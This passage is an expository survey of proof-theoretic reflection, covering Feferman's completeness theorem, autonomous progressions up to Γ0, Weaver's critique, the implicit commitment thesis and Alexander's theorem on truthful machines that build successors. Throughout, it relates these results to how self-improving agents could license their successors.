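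Feferman's own proof is hard, and Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that this is why few people know it. It connects iterated reflection to the *ω-rule*, which infers "for every n, φ(n)" from the infinitely many separate cases. In the *recursive* version of the rule, a program must produce the proofs of all the cases. Joseph Shoenfield had shown in 1959 that PA with the recursive ω-rule proves every true arithmetical sentence. Feferman showed that iterated uniform reflection can simulate every such proof.

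Pakhomov and colleagues give new proofs, one of which Feferman could have found with the tools of his day. It uses Löb's theorem from 1955 and a result that Kurt Schütte published in 1956, three years before Shoenfield. Schütte's paper was in German, and few people know that he published the result first.

### How reflection imitates the infinite rule

Schütte's idea was to search for a proof of a sentence ψ by working backwards. The search produces a tree with ψ at the root. Each node carries a finite list of sentences, and a proof has to show that at least one of them is true.

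The sentence "above every number there is a prime" gives a simple tree, if we count checking a condition by program as one step. The root has one branch for each number. On the branch for 7, we try 0, 1, 2 and so on until we reach 11, the first prime above 7. Every branch ends because the sentence is true. The branches for "above every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2" look much the same, but if there were a last such pair, the branch for any number above it would go on forever.

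"A or B" puts both A and B on the list, and "A and B" splits the branch in two. A "for every" sentence splits the branch into infinitely many, one for each number. A "there is" sentence stays on the list while the search tries one number after another. A branch ends when its list contains a true equation or inequality; otherwise it continues forever. All the branches end if and only if ψ is true.

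The proof then turns this tree into a progression of theories.

1. Put the nodes in a single order. Each node comes after everything that branches off from it, and the branches for smaller numbers come before those for larger ones. A program can compare any two nodes. An infinite branch of the tree gives an infinite descent in the order, and the converse also holds, so the order is well-founded exactly when ψ is true.
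2. Give each node s a theory U_s, which consists of PA and the uniform reflection axioms for the theories at all earlier nodes. The claim to prove is that U_s, together with uniform reflection for U_s, proves that some sentence on the list at s is true.
3. Consider a node s whose list is just "for every n, φ(n)". It has a branch for each n, which starts with φ(n). These nodes are all earlier than s. Suppose PA proves that the claim holds at every earlier node. U_s already has the reflection axioms for those nodes' theories, so PA proves that, for every n, U_s proves φ(n).
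4. Apply uniform reflection for U_s. It takes us from "for every n, U_s proves φ(n)" to "for every n, φ(n)". This is the step that the ω-rule would have made.
5. The other kinds of node need less work, and longer lists only add alternatives to each line. At the root, the claim says that U_root with its own uniform reflection proves ψ.

Going from single nodes in step 4 to the whole tree in step 5 seems to require induction along the order, and PA may be unable to prove that the order is well-founded. Löb's theorem, which also keeps an agent from trusting its own proofs, lets us avoid this induction. Let C be the statement that the claim holds at every node. If PA proves C, then for each node PA proves the claim for all earlier nodes, which is what step 3 assumes, so the claim holds at that node too. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves "if PA proves C, then C". By Löb's theorem, PA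 proves C.

Steps 1 to 5 do not require ψ to be true. If ψ is false, they give an unsound theory that proves ψ. The theory's order contains an infinite descent, so the theory does not belong to a genuine progression.

The reflection axioms have a larger role here than the consistency axioms have in Turing's proof, because the proof uses them at each "for every" node in the tree. But our reason to believe the resulting theory is still that the order is well-founded, and the order is well-founded only if ψ is true.

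*Heyting arithmetic* has the axioms of PA but not the law of excluded middle, so a proof of "A or B" has to establish one of the two. Frittaion showed that, over this base, iterated uniform reflection proves exactly the same sentences as the recursive ω-rule. These leave out some truths, such as "every program either halts or doesn't", because a constructive proof of that would have to give a method for deciding which. Completeness over PA therefore depends on classical logic as well as on reflection.

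### How far one has to go

If building ψ up from equations takes k steps, the order for the tree above has length below ω^(ω·(k+1)), so an order shorter than ω^(ω²) is always enough. Pakhomov and colleagues get much better bounds from a theorem of Christopher Ash and Julia Knight about orders that programs can compute.

Given a Π1 sentence, a program can build an order by listing one point and then searching for a counterexample. If it finds one, it adds infinitely many points after the first, arranged like the fractions, with another point between any two. The order has one point if the sentence is true and an infinite descent if it is false. Ash and Knight's construction does the same for more complex sentences. For a Π(2n+1) sentence, the order has length ω^n if the sentence is true. If it is false, further copies of ω^n follow, arranged like the fractions.

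Pakhomov and colleagues show that adding transfinite induction along this order to PA has the same effect as adding the sentence. Iterated uniform reflection proves this induction once we put one more point on top of the order, which gives a bound of ω^n + 1.

| True sentences of class | Example | Length that suffices along a computable order | Length that suffices in Kleene's O |
|---|---|---|---|
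| Π1 | Fermat's last theorem | 2 | ω+1 |
| Π3 | A given computable sequence of fractions converges | ω+1 | ω²+1 |
| Π5 | | ω²+1 | ω³+1 |
| Π(2n+1) | | ω^n + 1 | ω^(n+1) + 1 |

Kleene's notations need longer orders because they carry more information. A program can determine from a notation whether it stands for a successor or a limit, which it cannot do for every computable order.

For computable orders these bounds are sharp. For every n ≥ 1, some true Π(2n) sentence has no proof along any order of length at most ω^n that PA can verify is linear. The proof resembles the one about PA*. Let T be the theory obtained by reflection along a standard order of length ω^n, together with all true Σ(2n) sentences. Those sentences include the facts about how the initial parts of other orders fit into the standard one, so T proves everything provable along any of these orders. But a Σ(2n) formula can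 define the set of T's theorems, and no such formula can define the set of true Π(2n) sentences, so T fails to prove some true Π(2n) sentence.

Every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof at some notation in Kleene's O for an ordinal below ω^ω, and no smaller bound works for all of them. Jens Fenstad claimed a similar result in 1968, but Steven Savitt found a mistake in the proof a year later.

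Pakhomov and colleagues regard any such bound as a problem for Turing's idea of measuring a theorem's depth by the ordinal needed to prove it. The statement that ordinary set theory is consistent is Π1, so if it is true, some order of length 2 is enough to prove it, which makes it about as shallow as a statement can be by this measure. Natural notations avoid this, but Walsh noted in 2021 that the study of theories through natural ordinals had not yet reached full second-order arithmetic, which is far weaker than set theory.

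### The same axioms under another description

The strength of a reflection axiom, like that of a consistency statement, depends on which program lists the theory's axioms. Turing's proof uses one odd description of the axioms. According to Pakhomov and colleagues, Feferman's original proof uses many, each defined in terms of others, and we know that they describe the intended theories only if we know that the sentence in question is true. They quote Torkel Franzen, who called the theorem "a dramatic illustration of the role of intensionality in logic". (*Intensionality* here means that the result depends on how one describes a theory and not just on which axioms it has.)

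Franzen distinguishes these descriptions from a stranger kind that Feferman had studied in 1960. One such description goes through a list of PA's axioms and counts an axiom only if it and the axioms before it lead to no contradiction. If PA is consistent, this describes exactly the axioms of PA. Yet PA proves that the theory described this way is consistent, because the axioms in any proof of a contradiction could not all have counted. Gödel's second theorem does not apply because the description is not a program that lists axioms. One would have to inspect infinitely many possible proofs before counting even the first axiom. Feferman's progressions exclude such descriptions by requiring every theory to come with a program that lists its axioms, so Gödel's theorem applies at every stage.

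The distinction matters when an agent inspects a successor. Suppose a successor's code lists the axioms of PA while searching for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and adds the axiom 0 = 1 if it finds one. If there is no such number, the successor reasons in PA. A parent in PA+1 has uniform reflection for PA under its usual description, but it can't apply those axioms to this successor unless it can prove that the search never succeeds. Even if the successor's theory is in fact PA, a proof-based parent needs a proof that its code accepts only PA's axioms.

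### Choosing a path through the notations

The completeness theorem ranges over all notations, and many of these are not comparable. For example, if two different notations both denote ω, neither comes before the other. O therefore branches like a tree, and to get a single growing sequence of theories, one has to choose a *path*, which is a set of pairwise comparable notations containing one for every ordinal that has a notation.

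Feferman proved that some paths are complete, meaning that iterated uniform reflection along them proves every true sentence of arithmetic. One way to start building such a path requires a list of all the true sentences. We choose a notation whose theory proves the first sentence on the list, continue upwards from it to a notation whose theory proves the second, and so on.

There is no easier way to specify a complete path. If an arithmetical formula could define one, "some theory on the path proves this sentence" would be an arithmetical definition of truth for arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski showed cannot exist. Walsh cites the stronger result that even a *Σ¹₁ formula* cannot define a complete path. Such a formula may begin with "there is a set of numbers such that…", which is enough to define arithmetical truth, so defining a complete path is harder than defining the arithmetical truths.

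Theories along other paths fail to prove some very simple truths. In *Incompleteness along paths in progressions of theories*, Feferman and Spector (1962) considered paths defined by a *Π¹₁ formula*, which may begin with "for every set of numbers". O itself has a definition of this kind, and so do some of the paths through it. For any such path through O, there is a true Π1 sentence that no theory on the path proves, even though the path contains a notation for every ordinal that has one. A theory at a notation for ω+1 off the path does prove that sentence. Franzen points out that this incompleteness holds however one defines the theories, within some natural conditions, so it does not come from odd descriptions of axioms.

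Kreisel (1972), in *Which number theoretic problems can be solved in recursive progressions on Π11-paths*, drew a stronger conclusion from the same proof. If we have a question about each number n, and for every n some theory on the path proves the answer, then an ordinary program can answer all the questions. This is because, on a path of this kind, a single theory further up contains all the theories needed for the separate answers, and a program can search through its proofs.

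For example, let the questions be whether program number n ever halts. No program can answer all of these, so no theory on the path answers the question for some n. If that program did halt, even PA would prove it. So it never halts, and no theory on the path proves this.

### What the agent would need to know already

Let ψ be the sentence that a server eventually replies to every request, and suppose an agent in PA wants to know whether ψ is true. The agent can quickly write the search-tree programs for both ψ and not-ψ. One of the resulting theories proves ψ, and the other proves not-ψ. Exactly one of the two orders is well-founded, but to find out which, the agent has to find out whether ψ is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that recognizing a suitable notation is at least as hard as recognizing the truth of the sentence one wanted to prove.

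Testing is also less useful here than it was for Turing's notations, where a long enough run exposes any false one. If ψ is false, some request never gets a reply, and the matching branch of the tree goes on forever. At any given moment, this branch looks the same as one that will end later, so watching it never gives the agent proof that something is wrong.

An agent that uses a fixed program to choose its notations does worse than the paths of Feferman and Spector. The program's choices form a computable list, so every theorem the agent will ever prove belongs to one computably listed theory. If that theory is sound, it is incomplete and doesn't prove its own consistency. The agent can escape this limit only if something outside the program, such as a person, helps choose the notations.

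A designer who already knows that ψ is true doesn't need the special notation either, since adding ψ to the agent's axioms is simpler. An agent on its own could accept a notation only after proving in its present theory that the notation is genuine. In the best-known case, progressions with this rule stop at the ordinal Γ0.

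## Autonomous progressions: extending a theory only as far as it can justify

In the progressions of Turing and Feferman, a reasoner may use any genuine notation for an ordinal, even if they can't tell that it is genuine. Around 1960 Kreisel proposed the stricter rule that a reasoner may move to the theory at notation a only after proving, in a theory already reached, that the ordering up to a has no infinite descent. Progressions with this rule are called *autonomous* because the reasoner needs no outside help to choose notations.

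The rule would have protected the agent that received the program for Euler's conjecture. That program passes 400,000 tests, but its notation is not genuine, so a sound theory cannot prove that it is. The rule also blocks Turing's shortcut to Fermat's last theorem, since a proof that the special notation is genuine would already contain a proof of the theorem.

### The first permitted moves

Let stage α be the theory produced by α rounds of uniform reflection over PA, in the usual numbering. PA cannot express "this ordering has no infinite descent" in a single sentence, so the rule requires a proof of TI(α), transfinite induction up to α, stated with a letter that stands for an arbitrary property.

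1. PA proves induction up to every ordinal below ε0, so the reasoner may move to any stage below ε0. Stage 1 is enough for now.
2. Stage 1 is PA+1, which proves TI(ε0) by the theorem of Kreisel and Lévy. The reasoner may now jump to stage ε0.
3. The theory at stage ε0 proves induction up to every ordinal below ε_(ε0), the ε-number whose index is ε0. One of these is ε0 + 1, so the reasoner may take one more step, to stage ε0 + 1. The theory there proves TI(ε_(ε0)).
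4. The reasoner jumps to stage ε_(ε0). The same pair of moves leads on to stage ε_(ε_(ε0)), and so on.

These stages grow quickly, but they all lie below the first ordinal α for which ε_α = α. A theory at a stage below α proves induction only for ordinals below α, so no finite number of moves reaches α. According to Halbach, the whole progression proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA with a truth predicate for arithmetic, a second truth predicate for the language that includes the first, and so on through all the finite levels.

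A reasoner can go much further if its theories also cover sets of numbers, or if each new stage adds its own concept of truth. Kreisel considered the version with sets because he wanted to settle a question in the philosophy of mathematics.

### Γ0, the limit for predicative analysis

*Predicativists* hold that sets must be built up step by step, so a set's definition may refer only to sets that are already available. Suppose someone defines X as the set of numbers that belong to every set with a certain property. If X itself might have the property, the definition refers to X before X exists, and a predicativist rejects it. Henri Poincaré, Bertrand Russell and Hermann Weyl defended forms of this view. Kreisel suggested that an autonomous progression, starting from a theory of numbers and sets, would show exactly what a predicativist who accepts the natural numbers can prove.

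In the 1960s, Feferman and Schütte independently found how far an autonomous progression can go. For every ordinal below Γ0 (gamma-zero), a finite chain of notations leads from one for 0 to one for that ordinal, and the theory S_a at each notation a in the chain proves that the next notation is genuine. No such chain leads to Γ0 itself.

To see how large Γ0 is, we need a sequence of functions due to Oswald Veblen. The first is φ_0(α) = ω^α. The next, φ_1, lists the ordinals that φ_0 leaves unchanged, which are the ε-numbers, so φ_1(0) = ε0. Then φ_2 lists the ordinals that φ_1 leaves unchanged, and φ_2(0) is the limit of the progression over PA described above. In general, φ_β lists the ordinals that all the earlier functions leave unchanged, and β can itself be infinite. Now start with 1 and keep putting the result back in as the index:

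*γ_0 = 1, γ_1 = φ_1(0) = ε0, γ_2 = φ_(ε0)(0), γ_3 = φ_(γ_2)(0), …*

Γ0 is the first ordinal above all of these. It is still countable, and a program can compare the names of any two ordinals below it.

The progression stops at Γ0 because each proof that a notation is genuine uses only sets that the current stage supplies. The sets available at γ_n are enough to prove that γ_(n+1) has no infinite descent, so the reasoner can move to γ_(n+1), where more sets become available. Each move therefore advances the reasoner by one term of the sequence, and Γ0 lies above all the terms. *Predicative well-ordering* (2018) describes a version with infinite proofs that has the same limit. In that version, the reasoner begins with proof trees of height ε0 and may use trees of height α once they have proved that α is well-ordered.

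### Weaver's objection

The standard view is that Γ0 marks the limit of predicative reasoning. The most detailed attack on this view, *Predicativity beyond Γ0* (Weaver 2007), starts from a general principle about rational people. If we can show that a rational person would accept every statement in some set, then that person should be able to see this too, and go beyond the set, for example by asserting that it is consistent. So the set did not contain everything they would accept.

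The objection applies to Γ0 because the argument that leads from γ_n to γ_(n+1) is essentially the same for every n. A predicativist accepts ordinary induction on the whole numbers, so they should conclude that the notations for all the γ_n are genuine. It follows that the notation for Γ0 is genuine too.

Formally, the dispute is about the difference between a rule and an axiom. Kreisel's predicativist follows this rule:

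*Having proved that a is genuine and that S_a proves A, conclude A.*

Weaver asks why they do not also accept the corresponding general statement:

*For every a, if a is genuine and S_a proves A, then A.*

The rule yields every ordinal below Γ0, and the general statement yields Γ0 as well. In *Is set theory indispensable?* (2009), Weaver calls this criticism decisive.

Weaver allows that some reasoners could escape the principle. A finitist, for instance, might not recognise an infinite set of statements as a legitimate object, or a language might have no way to express the set's consistency. Defenders of Γ0 usually claim that predicativists have some special limitation that keeps them from grasping the whole series at once. Kreisel made three attempts to say what it is:

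- The general statement uses the concept of predicative proof, which has no place in predicative mathematics. Weaver replies that each use of the rule relies on the same concept.
- Later proofs in the series use sets that do not yet exist at earlier stages, so nobody can survey the series in advance. Weaver replies that this would stop a predicativist much sooner. Even to reach level ω of the hierarchy of sets, they have to see that every finite level exists without building the levels one at a time.
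- A predicativist extracts the soundness of S_a from the details of the proof that a is genuine, and this has to be done afresh each time. Kreisel did not work this out. Weaver thinks that if someone did, a predicativist could formalise the method and reflect on it once, which would give the general statement.

Feferman later designed systems that do not mention ordinals. One of them introduces new symbols stage by stage. He argued that nobody can judge this whole system correct, because there is no stage at which all its symbols have a meaning. Weaver answers that it is enough to accept the procedure that generates the symbols.

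Weaver's argument is the stronger one when applied to people. Someone who understands why each step is safe, and sees that the reason is always the same, has no obvious grounds for stopping at Γ0. The evidence for Γ0 is that nine formal systems, some with quite different motivations, all have this limit. Weaver concedes that so many approaches seem unlikely to reach the same wrong answer, but argues that each is both too weak and, in some respect, too strong. For example, Weaver objects that Kreisel's rule is too strong. A proof that a is genuine shows only that induction up to a works for *sets*, but proving that all the theories up to S_a are sound requires induction on a property that does not define a set a predicativist would recognise.

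For a program, however, the general principle cannot hold of everything it accepts. Let S be the set of all sentences that a consistent program with enough arithmetic will ever accept. If the program derived that it would accept everything in S, and therefore asserted that S is consistent, this assertion would belong to S. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S would then be inconsistent. So any such program has some true description of its own conclusions that it cannot endorse. A program can coherently have Kreisel's rule without the general statement.

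Yudkowsky and Herreshoff nevertheless take up Weaver's objection as a test for self-improving agents. If the designers can see that an agent would be right to accept every theory in a series, the agent ought to be able to see it too. An agent in PA+n fails this test, because its designers can see that PA+(n+1) is just as trustworthy. An agent with Kreisel's rule fails it at a much higher level. (An endless chain of theories, described below, is one attempt to pass.)

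### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

Kreisel's rule governs how far a reasoner may go, but it doesn't justify the individual steps. PA does not prove RFN(PA), so the move from PA to PA+1 needs some justification other than a proof in PA. According to Feferman, reflection only brings out what the reasoner had already accepted. Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, quotes Feferman's view that reflection reveals what one ought to accept "on the same fundamental grounds" as the theory. Philosophers now call this the *implicit commitment thesis*.

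Walter Dean objects that some people have good reasons to accept a theory but no stronger one. William Tait identified finitism, the view that mathematics should deal only with finite objects and calculations on them, with primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA. Daniel Isaacson argued that PA has a similar status for anyone who relies only on their grasp of the whole numbers. Dean calls such theories *epistemically stable*. If he is right, the thesis wrongly implies that a finitist makes a mistake by declining to assert that primitive recursive arithmetic is consistent.

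Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, replies that a person is committed only if they can recognise a description of the theory as a description of what they accept. Brauer thinks a finitist cannot do this for primitive recursive arithmetic, so Dean's example does not count against the thesis. But Brauer grants that Isaacson's view does refute the thesis in its most general form.

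Brauer also gives a positive argument that if you have no mathematical reason to doubt the axioms of S, you have no reason to doubt "if S proves A, then A". Suppose you did have a reason to doubt it. Then there would be a plausible scenario in which S proves A and A is false. But a doubt about a theorem is also a doubt about the axioms used to prove it, so you would have a reason to doubt the axioms after all.

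Brauer's argument is persuasive for a person but much less so for a machine. A nonstandard model of PA + ¬Con(PA) is a scenario of this kind, with 0 = 1 as A. Brauer can dismiss it because we understand that a proof has to be finite. PA's axioms do not capture this understanding, so an agent that has only those axioms cannot use it. The argument also gives only local reflection, which is not enough for a parent whose successor has infinitely many possible actions.

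Horsten splits the thesis in two. The strong version, that anyone who accepts PA is rationally *required* to accept its consistency, is false for Dean's reasons. Horsten defends the weak version, that they *can come to know* its consistency without justifying it, using Crispin Wright's idea of *entitlement*. Someone who reads the time from a watch assumes that the watch works without having checked it. According to Wright, relying on such an assumption is legitimate if there is no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would need further assumptions that are no more secure.

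In Horsten's account, a mathematician who has only ever used PA gets to Con(PA) in three steps:

1. They notice that they are disposed to accept anything with a proof in PA. Until now they had used the axioms without thinking about themselves as a user of them.
2. They realise that if they ever derived a contradiction, their whole project would collapse. They have therefore been relying on PA's consistency all along.
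3. They must now either give up some of their commitment to PA or believe that it is consistent. They have no reason to give it up, so they form the belief.

Horsten claims this only for consistency. For an agent, that covers only goals that require something never to happen. *Truth is Simple* (Horsten and Leigh, 2017) had argued for a similar entitlement to reflection principles, but Horsten now finds its description of the process not detailed enough to be convincing.

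### Two principles that imply uniform reflection

Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai take a more mathematical approach. They do not describe how anyone comes to accept a reflection principle. They ask which conditions a person's commitments should satisfy, and Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, restate two:

- **Invariance.** If a fast procedure turns every proof in T into a proof in T′, and a weak theory of arithmetic can verify this, then the commitments of T are also commitments of T′.
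- **Reflection.** If a weak theory of arithmetic proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all *axioms* of T, then "for every n, φ(n)" is a commitment of T.

Both sound modest, but together they imply that RFN(T) is a commitment of T. The proof takes a formula φ and extends T to a theory T′ by adding, for each pair of numbers p and n, the axiom "if p codes a proof of φ(n) in T, then φ(n)". T already proves each of these axioms. If p does code such a proof, T proves φ(n), and if it doesn't, T proves that it doesn't. T′ therefore has the same theorems as T, and its proofs are easy to translate into proofs in T, so by Invariance its commitments are commitments of T. By Reflection, T′ is committed to the general sentence "for every p and n, if p codes a proof of φ(n) in T, then φ(n)", which is the uniform reflection axiom for φ.

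Neither principle alone achieves anything like this. Invariance holds if a theory has no commitments beyond its own axioms, and Łełyk and Nicolai show that the second principle alone adds no new theorems to a theory whose axioms come from a scheme like PA's. Someone who shares Dean's doubts can therefore accept either principle but not both. The second principle seems natural for an axiom scheme that a person grasps as a whole, such as induction, but less natural for a list padded with theorems, because accepting the original theory only involves accepting those theorems one at a time.

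Łełyk and Nicolai also repeat the process, treating the commitments as a new theory with commitments of its own. They prove that this yields α rounds of uniform reflection for every α below ω². They conjecture that it reaches at least ω^ω, which is still far below Γ0.

### Recent doubts, and a theory that reflection ruins

Recent work has made the thesis look weaker. *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (2025) examines several arguments for it and rejects them all. It suggests that a soundness proof is meant to explain why a reflection principle is true, not to give us a reason to believe it. Halbach goes further and suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". On this view, people who accept PA quickly add a concept of truth, or the belief that the numbers exist as a structure, and informally prove PA sound. They then forget the extra assumptions and credit the result to PA.

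Halbach supports this suspicion with an example in which repeated reflection leads to inconsistency. The starting theory is PA with a truth predicate, induction for sentences that contain it, and axioms on which truth respects "not", "and" and "for every". For example, the negation of a sentence is true exactly when the sentence is not. This theory looks reasonable and has no new theorems about numbers. Each later stage adds the statement that all theorems of the previous stage are true. At every finite stage, all the arithmetical theorems are correct. The union of the finite stages is *ω-inconsistent*, meaning that, for some property, it proves of each particular number that the number has the property, and also proves that some number lacks it. One stage later, at ω+1, the theory is inconsistent.

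Kreisel's rule would not have prevented this, because it checks only the notation, and PA easily proves that ω+1 has no infinite descent. If PA is sound, nothing similar can happen to PA itself, since every stage above a sound theory is sound, but an agent in PA has no proof that PA is sound.

A natural precaution is to check that a theory is compatible with its own reflection principles before extending it. Martin Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai proposed this as a criterion of trustworthiness. In their proposal, a theory of truth that passes the test gains its strength from a hierarchy of reflection principles, which stops producing new theorems at Γ0. *Minimising disquotational truth* (Brocci and Leigh, 2026) adopts the criterion but objects that this strength comes from reflection and has little to do with truth. Brocci and Leigh construct a theory of truth that goes well beyond Γ0 by allowing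 proofs that loop back on themselves, provided the loops pass a syntactic check.

An agent could not carry out the trustworthiness test on its own theory T, because a proof that T is compatible with RFN(T) would also show that T is consistent. A theory can also pass the test and still be false. Let T be PA with the extra axiom "ordinary set theory is inconsistent". If set theory is consistent, the axiom is false, yet adding uniform reflection to T leads to no contradiction. An agent with this theory could extend it through every stage that Kreisel's rule allows without meeting a contradiction, and still wait forever for an alarm set to ring when a program derives 0 = 1 in set theory.

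In *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism*, Cheng (2026) calls the implicit commitment thesis contested and gives other reasons for preferring PA + Con(PA) to PA + ¬Con(PA). The first theory is stronger in a precise sense and fits the hierarchy of theories that mathematicians use, while the second proves a false Σ1 sentence. These are good reasons for a mathematician, but they come from experience with many theories and a prior understanding of the ordinary numbers, so an agent limited to proofs in PA could not act on them.

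### Who could authorise the step

Suppose an agent that reasons in T wants to start using T + RFN(T). Kreisel's rule allows this, since 1 is plainly an ordinal. But an agent cannot license a theory stronger than its own, so it needs permission from somewhere other than T.

The designer can give it in advance by writing Kreisel's rule into the agent's program. The agent then climbs the progression without asking anyone. But as with any fixed program for choosing notations, everything the agent will ever prove belongs to a single theory, U, which the designer has in effect given it from the start. U is stronger than PA+10^100, but it is likewise a theory fixed in advance.

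Once such an agent has climbed to stage α+1, it can license a successor at stage α, which may be far above the stage where the parent began. But the parent can't let the successor climb freely, because with Kreisel's rule the successor could eventually prove everything in U, including everything in the theory the parent used to approve it. The parent can only let the successor climb to a fixed stage below the parent's own.

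A second machine with a stronger theory could prove T + RFN(T) sound and report the result, but then someone would have to vouch for that machine. Cheng points out that requiring every certifying theory to have its own certificate leads to a regress that no finite agent can complete. At some point, someone has to rely on a theory without a proof that it is sound.

That could be a human operator who stays in contact with the agent and approves new axioms when it needs them. Unlike the agent, the operator has a reason to believe T that does not consist of proofs in T. A problem arises when the agent builds a successor that will also accept axioms from the operator. To license this successor, the parent has to assume that the operator will approve only true axioms. No theory of arithmetic proves this claim about a person's judgement, so the designer would have to supply it as an axiom.

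Finally, the designer could let the agent authorise itself through something like Horsten's entitlement, which would permit it to rely on its theory as long as it has found no reason to doubt it. The agent would no longer act only on proofs. Horsten stipulates from the outside that the mathematician in the example has a true theory and is justified in believing it. An agent whose theory contains the false axiom about set theory could go through the same three steps and conclude that it was just as entitled.

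## Alexander's theorem on machines that build machines they know to be truthful

In the stacks and progressions above, every agent reasons in a theory with an assigned ordinal level. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Samuel Alexander (2019) showed that, under certain assumptions, agents without assigned theories cannot go on building successors forever either. Alexander's agents can learn mathematics in any way, even from a professor they trust, and the ordinals come from what they end up knowing.

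### Programs that print programs

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, looks for a simple mathematical picture of machines that build machines. Defining such a machine as a program that prints programs is too weak, because the printed programs may be unable to print programs themselves. Requiring the printed programs to print programs too moves the same problem down one layer, and adding more layers never removes it.

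Alexander's solution is a definition that refers to itself. The *notations* are the smallest set of programs such that a program belongs exactly when everything it prints also belongs. Each notation stands for the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinal of every notation it prints.

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | The program for 0 | 1 |
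| Print('Print('End')') | The program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that prints End, then wraps its last output in another Print command and prints that, forever | The programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on | ω |
| A program that prints the text of this loop and stops | The program for ω | ω+1 |

The first program qualifies because it prints nothing, and so prints nothing outside the set. The word "smallest" excludes a program that prints its own text, since nothing requires the set to contain that program. If we run a notation, then run one of the programs it prints, and continue in this way, we always reach a program that prints nothing.

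Starting the loop from the program for ω rather than from End gives a notation for ω·2, and a more complex loop gives ω². The system is a simplified version of Kleene's O.

### A score for what an agent knows

Suppose we order a machine to list forever every fact it knows, and then cut off all its inputs. Alexander counts the machine as *knowing* a sentence if the sentence would appear on that list. *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) defends a definition of this kind against the charge of circularity, on the grounds that a machine with general intelligence would already understand the everyday word "know" in the order.

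An agent's score is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal that has a notation the agent knows to be a notation. For example, an agent has a score of ω if it knows that the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on are notations, but doesn't know that the loop that prints them all is one too.

An agent gets no credit for a notation that it cannot recognise as genuine. One example is a notation that, like Turing's for Fermat's last theorem, is genuine only if some unproved conjecture is true.

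For every truthful machine, the program that prints all the notations the machine would ever list stands for exactly the machine's score. Another machine can know that this program is a notation, but the machine itself cannot, because its score would then have to be greater than itself.

### Why the parent scores higher than the child

Alexander's theorem concerns a parent A and its successor, or child, B. *If A and B are truthful, and A knows B's code and knows that B is truthful, then A's score is higher than B's.* The proof has five steps.

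1. From B's code, A writes a program P that prints every program B would ever list as a notation. A can do this by pasting B's code into a general simulator.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything P prints is a notation.
3. A knows that a program is a notation if everything it prints is one. So A knows that P is a notation.
4. P stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those on B's list, which is B's score.
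5. A's score is greater than the ordinal of every notation that A recognises. P is one of these, so A's score is greater than B's.

Suppose B recognises notations for all ordinals below ω·2 and no others. Then B's score is ω·2, and P is a notation for ω·2. A recognises P, so A's score is at least ω·2 + 1.

It follows that there can be no infinite line of truthful machines in which each knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful, because their scores would form an infinite descending sequence of ordinals. This corollary does not mention the score, so it holds whether or not the score measures anything of interest. It also covers a machine that rewrites itself, if we count the new version as the child.

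The proof needs no self-referring sentence. Its formal version uses a language without addition or multiplication, so, as Alexander points out, the results do not depend on Gödel's diagonal method. The Löbian obstacle for agents that reason in theories does depend on that method, so the two arguments use different methods to conclude that chains are finite.

Alexander (2018) had used similar reasoning in *Mathematical shortcomings in a simulated universe* to argue that if we design a computer-simulated civilization, the mathematics it records is either untrustworthy or weaker than our own.

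### What the theorem assumes

The formal version makes the following assumptions:

- **Deduction.** Each agent knows all logical truths, and if it knows A and knows that A implies B, it knows B.
- **Truthfulness.** Everything that either agent knows is true.
- **Knowledge of the code.** For every property that the language can express, the parent knows a program that lists exactly the numbers that the child knows to have the property.
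- **Knowledge of truthfulness.** For every formula φ(x), the parent knows that, for every number n, if the child knows φ(n), then φ(n).
- **The rule for notations.** The parent knows that a program is a notation if everything it prints is one.

The fourth assumption is uniform reflection with "the child knows" in place of "T proves". The proof uses it for only one formula, "x is a notation", so the theorem also covers a parent that trusts its child about notations and nothing else. It does not cover a parent that trusts its child only about arithmetic, because no formula of arithmetic defines the set of notations. (In a footnote, Alexander sets aside the known infinite chains of theories for this reason.)

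The parent does not need to know that it is itself truthful. The converse of the theorem fails, because one agent can score higher than another without knowing the other's code or that the other is truthful. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's stack, by contrast, an agent at a higher level can always license one at a lower level.

The theorem puts no limit on how long a line of machines can be. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) describes families of truthful machines in which every machine knows the codes of all the others and also knows that those below it in a chosen order are truthful. The order can be any well-founded order that a program can list.

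The assumption least likely to hold in practice is that the parent *knows* its child is truthful. Alexander uses the theorem to argue against taking for granted an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design still more intelligent ones. Alexander argues that a designer who wants a highly intelligent child will design it to believe no mathematical falsehoods, and will therefore know that it is truthful. But a designer can aim for truthfulness without knowing that the child has it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, has the full code of its successors but does not know that everything they conclude is true, so the theorem does not apply to it.

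The theorem also doesn't directly cover a child that goes on learning. Alexander replies that a machine has made only finitely many observations at any given time, and that we could tell the parent what they were before comparing the two. This reply works only if the parent receives the same information and knows that the child is still truthful after learning it. If a human operator tells only the child about a notation for a very large ordinal, the child may overtake the parent.

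### Two parents with secrets

Alexander also describes an exception, in which two machines build a child together. Each writes part of the code and hides it from the other, so neither knows the whole. If the two trust each other, both can trust the child, but neither can write the program P from step 1. The theorem therefore does not rule out the child scoring higher than both parents.

Alexander compares this with the *Knight–Darwin Law* in biology, which states that no line of organisms can fertilise itself forever without occasionally crossing with another individual. Similarly, an endless line of truthful machines, each known by its maker to be truthful, must occasionally include a child with more than one parent.

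The exception works only if the parents are also partly opaque to each other. If one parent knew its partner's code and everything the partner had to work with, it could describe the hidden half as "whatever my partner would write", which is enough to construct P. Their mutual trust therefore has to come from something other than reading code, and Alexander does not say what. This is a serious gap for a proof-based agent, because its licensing argument starts from the successor's source code.

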